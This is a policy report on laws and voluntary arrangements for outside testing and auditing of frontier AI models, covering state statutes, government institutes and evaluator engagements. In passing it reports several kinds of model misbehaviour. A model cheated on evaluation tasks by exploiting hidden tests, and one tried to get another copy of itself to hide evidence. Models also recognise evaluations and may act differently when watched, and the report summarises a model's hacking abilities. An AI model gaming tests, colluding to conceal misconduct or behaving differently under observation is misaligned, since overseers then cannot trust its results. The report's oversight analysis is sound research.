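# Requiring leading AI companies to use external assessors: how a legal mandate would fit with voluntary testing before release

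## What external assessment means, and which companies it concerns

In an external assessment, people outside an AI company examine its models or how it manages their dangers. The assessor may be a nonprofit laboratory, an auditing firm or a public body. The companies concerned are the few that build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with very large amounts of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, already voluntarily let outsiders test some of their models before release.

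On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed an act that requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that no other state had gone that far. A bill in Congress would have a federal agency examine models before release. It was with two House committees in mid-November.

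People use "assessment", "evaluation" and "audit" almost interchangeably. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups together every arrangement in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI models or systems. The usual argument for all of them is that a company reviewing itself has a conflict of interest, and that its staff will check only what they think to check. The broad term is good enough for general discussion, but a statute needs a narrower one, because testing a model and checking a company's records are different work and require different access.

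### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a broad body of data, then adjusts it by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (training in which the model gets a score for what it does). Around this point the company's staff may start using the model for work such as programming or research. This use, called internal deployment, can begin well before any customer hears of the model. Pre-deployment testing by outsiders tends to happen when the model is nearly final. The company keeps modifying the model after release, sometimes so much that customers are in effect using a different one.

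Outside evaluators could examine a model at any of these points, but they have mostly done so in the last days before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice. But in mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have access similar to that of employees, which could let them examine a model during internal deployment too.

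State legislatures use the word "deploy" more narrowly than engineers do. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), define it in nearly the same way. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the purpose is mainly evaluation. A developer can therefore give an unreleased model to a testing laboratory without triggering the duties that come with release. Internal use is not deployment either, but all three states require a large developer to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

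### Evaluation, audit and government review

Suppose that a company called Calder has built a model called Heron and plans to release it in six weeks.

A biology laboratory gets access to Heron and gives it a few hundred problems about growing and altering viruses. Heron does as well as trained virologists. This is a model evaluation of what Heron can do. Other evaluators might study how Heron behaves when it has a chance to cheat on a task, or how easily a user can get around its safeguards. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to be sure such results mean much outside the test settings.

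An auditor checks whether Calder did what it had to do. Calder has published a safety framework that sets out which dangers it tests for, what results count as alarming and how it responds to them. The auditor reads the test records, confirms that a senior manager reviewed them and that Calder added safeguards when Heron crossed the line, and finds everything in order. Calder passes its compliance audit even though the evaluation found alarming capabilities in Heron. Conversely, if Heron were hopeless at virology but Calder released it without the report that the law requires, the auditor would record a violation even though the laboratory had found nothing to worry about. An auditor who measures a company against its own framework will also pass a company whose framework is lax.

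The third activity is review by a government that can delay release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026. Under the bill, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it, Calder would have to give the National Security Agency access to Heron before its first release. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and Calder could generally release Heron only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. The extension would make Calder miss its release date by more than two weeks, even if the agency had no objection. Heron might also satisfy every private tester and still be held up by the agency. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. If the government missed its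 deadline, the bill would let Calder release Heron without a verdict.

As of November 2026, federal review before release was voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2 told agencies to develop a framework under which developers can offer the government access for up to 30 days, and it states that the framework does not authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance. The government can still affect whether a model is available. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government.

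Some apparent contradictions in the press come from treating these activities as one. For example, NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluations. That is defensible if "evaluation" means testing models, but it would mislead a reader who takes the word to include audits, because Illinois had made compliance audits compulsory nearly three months earlier.

### Promise, contract and statute

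An outside evaluation or audit can rest on a promise, a contract or a statute, and the difference shows when somebody falls short.

At the end of September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Each company can reinterpret or drop its pledge. If one does, journalists can complain, customers can leave, and a regulator might pursue the company if it misled the public, but a court could enforce very little on the basis of the pledge alone.

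Both parties must agree to change a contract, and either can in principle sue over a breach. The public is not a party and usually has no say. The evaluator is not in a strong position either. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Even if an agreement like SecureBio's is a binding contract, an evaluator that sued over a lost day would probably not be invited to test the next model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants a legal mandate, says the companies "have all the bargaining power".

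Only a legislature can change a statute, and the statute determines who can enforce it. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York's act sets the same amounts and also gives enforcement to the state's Attorney General. Both acts state that they create no private right of action, so an evaluator that a company shut out, or a person whom a model harmed, would have to find a remedy in some other law. If the Attorney General has other priorities, the penalties for skipping an audit or violating a framework go unenforced.

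The state laws also contain a hybrid. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and in Illinois and New York breaking one's own framework is punishable. That gives the company's promise the force of law, but the company still writes the promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws list the subjects the framework must address and leave most of the terms to the developer.

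### Who is covered

Illinois, New York and California all use the same two tests. The first is computing power. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps, to train. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would need about 116 days to do that many. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the first training run and 2 × 10^25 on later adjustments exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

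The second test is revenue. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

A company qualifies as a "frontier developer" based on computing power alone. Its duties are fairly light. It must issue a basic report at each release, report serious incidents promptly, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The heavier duties, including the framework and the Illinois audit, apply only to large frontier developers. The main civil penalties in Illinois and New York also apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that breaches its duties there faces no fine under those clauses.

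Legislators use revenue and computing power as tests because a company can apply them early and without much argument, though neither measures danger. When California's legislature ordered a yearly review of its definitions, the first due by January 1, 2027, it told the reviewers to prefer tests that a developer can apply before training begins, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Revenue does well on all three criteria. Computing power does well on the first two, but an outsider may have to take the developer's word for the figure. Each test also makes up for a fault in the other, since revenue alone would cover supermarket chains, while computing power alone would put the full set of duties on a startup or research consortium that had borrowed a large cluster. The California findings in AGORA refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". New York separately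 exempts its accredited colleges and universities for academic research.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered only companies that also had more than $100 million in computing costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the state dropped this condition when it adopted California's coverage. The $500 million threshold also appears in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 under which outside bodies would audit large developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

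Suppose Calder has $3 billion in revenue and uses 3 × 10^26 operations in a training run. It meets both of the states' tests, revenue and computation, and would do so even if Heron turned out to be mediocre at everything. Suppose another company, Tarn, has 40 employees and $30 million in revenue. It spends 4 × 10^25 operations on a model, chooses its biology data carefully, and matches Heron at virology. Tarn is not a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to give the three states a framework or a release report, and Illinois will not require it to hire an auditor. If it keeps training until it passes 10^26 operations, it becomes subject to the lighter duties. The heavier duties also depend on revenue, and they start after a delay. If Tarn's revenue rises to $600 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer in 2029, and the Illinois audit duty starts 90 days after that.

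People disagree about how worrying Tarn is. Defenders of narrow coverage see it as a strength. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a commentary on New York's original bill, answered complaints made on behalf of 9,000 startups by pointing out that the bill would have required nothing of any of them. California's legislature was less sure that narrow coverage would stay harmless, and acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

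A lawmaker who wants to cover Tarn now can define coverage by capability, as does the Senate bill that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in July. The bill would cover any model that shows, or "could be modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Tarn's model would probably qualify, because the definition doesn't depend on computing power or revenue. However, Tarn could not know before training whether the law applied to its model, and somebody would have to evaluate the model to find out whether the law required an evaluation. Coverage would be even harder to determine because it would also depend on what the model could do after others modified it.

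### What counts as catastrophic risk

The duties in all three states turn on "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or one that destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of a few things in it:

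- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The states exclude risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to.

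Sources differ on New York's casualty threshold. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people. The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text lowers the threshold to "more than fifty people", the same as in Illinois and California. Levi and colleagues, writing about Illinois in July 2026, still gave 100 for New York, along with the abandoned $100 million cost test. The amended definition covers an attack that could kill 70 people and do little property damage, which the original would have excluded.

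There is no scientific basis for choosing 50 or 100 specifically. An earlier draft of SB 53 also used 100, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, and included an audit requirement that was delayed until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law uses 50 and has no audit requirement.

The words "single incident" probably exclude more than the casualty figure does. If forty unconnected criminals each used Heron to steal $30 million, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. Harm that affects users one at a time, such as bad medical advice, is excluded for the same reason. Calder's framework has to cover only catastrophic risk as the statute defines it, so an auditor checking compliance has no reason to ask about other risks.

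## How companies arrange outside testing before release when no law requires it

On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, to a limited set of trusted organizations. At least three outside evaluators examined Sol that summer. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measured how much software work it could do on its own. SecureBio tested its abilities in biology. A third looked for deception, sabotage and "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, according to the list of system cards in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. No law required OpenAI to invite them. METR and SecureBio also published some of the terms they worked under, so readers can follow most of an engagement from start to finish.

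### GPT-5.6 Sol, step by step

The company decides whether an engagement happens. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its release) since it launched GPT-4, and that it lets outside teams apply their own methods. Neither METR nor SecureBio says when OpenAI approached it about Sol or whether other evaluators were refused access, so readers see only the engagements that both sides wanted.

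The company and the assessor next agree on a contract. METR (2026) worked under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement, which it does not reproduce, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report. Developers usually share non-public information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as *Frontier AI Auditing* explains (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo, who have signed such contracts or work with people who have.

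Then the company chooses which versions of the model to share and how to provide access. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to the model without having a copy of it. A railfree model has no outer filters and does not refuse requests as the public version has learned to. Tests of the public version partly measure those refusals, while tests of the railfree version show what someone could get out of the model after defeating them. METR could also read Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk and told METR about incidents it had seen during internal use.

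SecureBio tested with OpenAI's biology filters switched off and saw several checkpoints during its work. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate" and for a railfree version of it. That wording suggests SecureBio had to take OpenAI's word that this was the model customers would get.

METR's report and SecureBio's summary don't give the number of days the testers had. SecureBio did disclose that it had four business days, as mentioned earlier, for Astra, OpenAI's next flagship.

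METR ran Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. The trouble was that Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. On one task it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to count a cheat, and its estimate depended almost entirely on that decision:

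| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| As success | More than 270 hours |
| Discarded from the data | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |

The same runs could support a claim of a day and a half of work or of nearly seven working weeks. METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent assessment depended partly on the developer's own figures. OpenAI had rated Sol below the lower "High" level for self-improvement, but treated it as High in cybersecurity and in biological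 and chemical risk.

SecureBio got clearer results using four knowledge benchmarks, three sets of multi-step tasks and hands-on questioning by its own biologists. On three of the four knowledge benchmarks, Sol beat every model SecureBio had previously tested. In a task about evading the screening that DNA suppliers use, the railfree version reliably found a known but inconvenient way around one commercial screening program, while the launch candidate refused to try. The public was therefore relying on Sol's safeguards, which SecureBio tested only after the limited release. Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. It answered 99% of the safe ones correctly.

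The company reviews the assessor's report before publication. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that this review would check for confidential material, not safety conclusions, and METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result. But METR also discloses that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, which outsiders had no other way of getting. METR was free to publish anything based only on facts that had since become public.

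METR's report is dated the day of the limited release. Neither evaluator describes any change that OpenAI made to the model or the schedule in response to the evaluators' findings, though OpenAI may have made some. OpenAI described the limited release as a preview during which testing would continue before wider availability, so SecureBio's 66% result could have arrived in time to be useful, but SecureBio doesn't say whether OpenAI improved the safeguards in response.

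Evaluators keep some control. Under its published terms, SecureBio chooses its methods, writes its own report, and says publicly if its access was insufficient. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it is unfavorable. SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private and forbids companies from training on any part of its tests. These are good terms, but an evaluator can insist on them only if it is willing to refuse the work.

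### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic that autumn went much deeper. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked there from August 12 to October 29, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR was studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so it was assessing the company more than any one release.

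METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a possible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speedup to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. Deep access helped METR find strong evidence and judge weak evidence. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees had guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave those guesses very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

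The publication terms were better than those for Sol in one respect. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether findings depended on that material. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reporting that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

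Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the material was commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He also accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Both points seem right. If the evidence would help competitors speed up, a law forcing its publication would be a mistake, and someone would have to review the full version confidentially, but no regulator had a right to see it under the voluntary arrangement.

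### The pledges of September 2026

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down how fast they improve their models. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess how its models behave. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge the same day. Details of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer had already alarmed the field.

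Six days later Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access "comparable to an employee's", including observing models during training and speaking directly to staff. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said that many details were "still being worked out" and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. These are large gaps. An ordinary employee of a big company cannot read everything, so access "comparable to an employee's" could mean that of a senior safety researcher or of someone in accounting.

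Anthropic's deal with Accenture isn't exclusive. Anthropic said it would name other evaluators in the coming weeks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. It was also discussing having METR take part using METR's own funding, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic do not count toward the pledge, though. McCandlish says that work began well before the pledge and is separate from it. It is unclear how much access Accenture's evaluators had received by early December.

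The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed at the end of September. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the accord's external auditor or evaluator assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a narrower job than assessing whether a model is dangerous. If Calder, the imaginary developer from the previous section, has one weak filter on Heron and the filter works as designed, an assessor could report that the control is operating as intended. The report goes to an independent committee of the company's board, and the clause does not commit the company to publishing it.

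Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The external-assessment clause also sets no date or frequency and doesn't mention release, so a company could comply with one assessment a year unrelated to any launch. The signatories said they would meet to establish standards, and that it might one day make sense to put the steps into law.

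OpenAI acted on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors and sets out protocols for dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and publication, among other things. Their assignments, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research examines selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data and records of flagged behavior, to find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
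- Goodfire analyzes models during training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it discovers.
- METR runs two assessments, one of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and one of monitoring, both on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce looks for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its own models.

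Depending on the assignment, assessors can see source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, which is far more than METR had for Sol. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Apollo also obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is a small concession for the company, and it greatly helps readers tell a clean result from one the assessor had no means of checking.

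### How commitments change

Several researchers told NPR that this is not what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. Apollo's staff may speak to pre-approved employees, but if anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. These limits matter because assessors can only request records they know exist, and they often learn about others from an engineer's passing remark. An employee worried about a training run is also less likely to speak up if management will hear about it first.

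OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary of November 28, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but says it does not meet Altman's September pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge. The Accord asks for less than the pledge did. In about nine weeks, "employee-like access" had become access to particular systems for particular projects. No contract required OpenAI to keep the pledge.

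Anthropic changed its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more openly. The policy once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

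A serious argument for the change is that a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one, and the public would then gain little from the pause. But the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what competitors were doing, and frontier companies are seldom far enough ahead to feel safe pausing. The pledge disappeared just when competition made it hard to keep. The Illinois and New York laws would not have prevented this, since they let developers rewrite their frameworks.

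A company has some freedom in deciding whether a threshold applies, even when the wording stays the same. Alongside its main assessment, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, using a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but also thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider without the internal data would have struggled to make that argument, which supports giving assessors deep access. Still, METR could only publish its opinion. Anthropic kept the power to decide whether its threshold had been reached, and McCandlish promised a company report on the subject.

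### Limits that a law would not remove

Some of the problems so far come from short deadlines and restrictive contracts, which a legislature could change, while others come from the current state of testing science.

A test result may not hold outside the test. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating, and METR thinks that cheating rates also vary with the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. A small change in the setup could therefore change the result even if the model stayed the same. Generalizing from a test is harder still when a model has tools and works alongside other models. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from evaluating a model to evaluating a system to evaluating several interacting agents adds sources of variation. Brundage and colleagues write that a finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, because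 companies keep changing the model and the software around it.

A second problem is that models increasingly recognize tests. METR saw Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. If Heron behaves well only when it suspects a test, Calder can learn very little from a favorable result about how Heron acts when it doesn't suspect one.

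Developers can try to make the test look like ordinary work. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal use, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. This is better evidence than artificial puzzles would give. But a capable model might also recognize the simulation as a test, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment results can show.

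METR found Sol's visible misbehavior somewhat reassuring, because a company that catches clumsy cheating would probably catch something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to hide it. A clean report could then mean that the model is safe or that it hides misbehavior well. METR says a traditional test before release cannot distinguish these cases, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A law requiring only the traditional test would therefore miss the problem, but one requiring deeper access might help.

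Third, models are becoming too capable for the existing tests, and a law requiring tests would not ensure that good ones exist. A horizon of 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its task suite, and after METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the longest tasks. SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks can still measure improvement, since Sol scored 68% on the one covering knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold. But Sol outscored every human expert on all four benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had done. Comparison with experts once made these scores easy to interpret, but evaluators now need another way to explain what a further nine percentage points would let a malicious user do.

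Evaluation is still useful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. Evaluators could not have reached this important finding without access to models.

### The case for keeping it voluntary

Speed is the easiest advantage of voluntary testing to demonstrate. Altman's pledge had shortcomings, but OpenAI's four assessors had signed agreements about nine weeks after he made it. Illinois's audit duty starts nearly 18 months after it was enacted. At their recent pace, the companies will have released several more generations of models in that time.

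Voluntary arrangements also let evaluators change their methods when the old ones stop working. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the participating companies as a whole instead of testing a single model before its launch. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of release schedules. A statute written a year earlier might well have required a test before each release, perhaps with a time-horizon figure, and evaluators would now have to produce that figure even though METR considers it unreliable.

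The argument that a mandate could make companies less candid is harder to assess. OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehavior. A company may be less forthcoming if it expects the evaluator's notes to reach a prosecutor. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology also says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organizations commissioning an assessment to satisfy a law tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Experience with compliance work elsewhere gives some reason to believe this, but nobody can check it for frontier AI yet because the first compulsory audits are more than a year away.

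Voluntary access can also make evaluators less candid. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators feel they must watch what they say about a company, "because we want them to let us back in". Readers of a published report can't tell whether an evaluator softened a sentence for that reason. The favorable record of voluntary testing also comes entirely from companies that agreed to it, at times they chose, so lawmakers can learn little from it about what a company would do with a model it had reason to hide.

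METR, which has as much experience with these arrangements as anyone, supports working out the practical details of outside evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. In the same note, it warns the public not to treat its evaluation of Sol as "robust formal oversight".

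## What government institutes test, and on what authority

Only a government could provide more formal oversight. Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Like METR, both need a company's consent to test a model before release. But they can draw on classified government knowledge, and they answer to politicians.

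### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. UK AISI had early access to it, according to *That Mythos Moment*, an account by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep making its tests harder.

The AI Security Institute's simpler tests are "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests an isolated skill, while a real attacker has to chain together dozens of steps across several machines.

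UK AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The exact rate matters less to a defender than whether the model can succeed at all, because an attacker can try again.

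Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. A tester who allowed fewer tokens would have measured lower performance from the same model.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but that the tests did not show whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second simulation focused on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence that industrial systems are safe from it.

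The AI Security Institute later tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. This checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, though the increase could be due to chance. It also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

UK AISI's report put no obligation on Anthropic. Its advice to install security updates, control access and keep thorough logs is for organizations that an attacker might target. The report doesn't give the terms on which Anthropic provided the model or mention any findings shared only with Anthropic. It gives the scores, the method and its weaknesses, but readers can't tell whether Anthropic received a fuller version or changed anything as a result.

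### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026, bringing the total to five. Meta and Nvidia, which signed the White House accord in September, were not among the five.

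The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on advanced models still unreleased. Developers often give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, as OpenAI did with Sol for METR and SecureBio. Specialists from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

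NIST summarizes the agreements but doesn't reproduce them, so outsiders don't know how much notice a company must give, whether it can withhold a model, or whether CAISI may publish a result the company dislikes. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI tells the developer what it found and the developer decides what to do.

By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why CAISI, which tests AI systems, had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). The article contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards.

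It still publishes general guidance. On October 16, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in issuing ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents break their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include using independent external auditors (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*) and notifying the government of incidents (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). This guidance is useful to a developer that wants to behave well, but it gives customers no information about any particular model.

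By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president had ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### The executive order of June 2

The president's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created a second route for government testing and gave CAISI no leading role in it. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the scheme and required them to consult several bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

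Under the scheme, the agencies set a threshold on a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models exceed it and so become "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organizations such as infrastructure operators can use the model to strengthen their defenses early.

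The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, though press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. If Calder planned to give Heron to a group of banks on October 31, the government could have it from October 1, and ordinary customers might not get it until December.

The threshold also depends only on hacking ability, so Heron would never become a covered model if it were mediocre at breaking into computers, even though it is as good as a trained virologist. CAISI could still test its biology skills under an agreement with Calder. The American AI Security Act, the House bill that would make federal review compulsory, also covers help with biological weapons.

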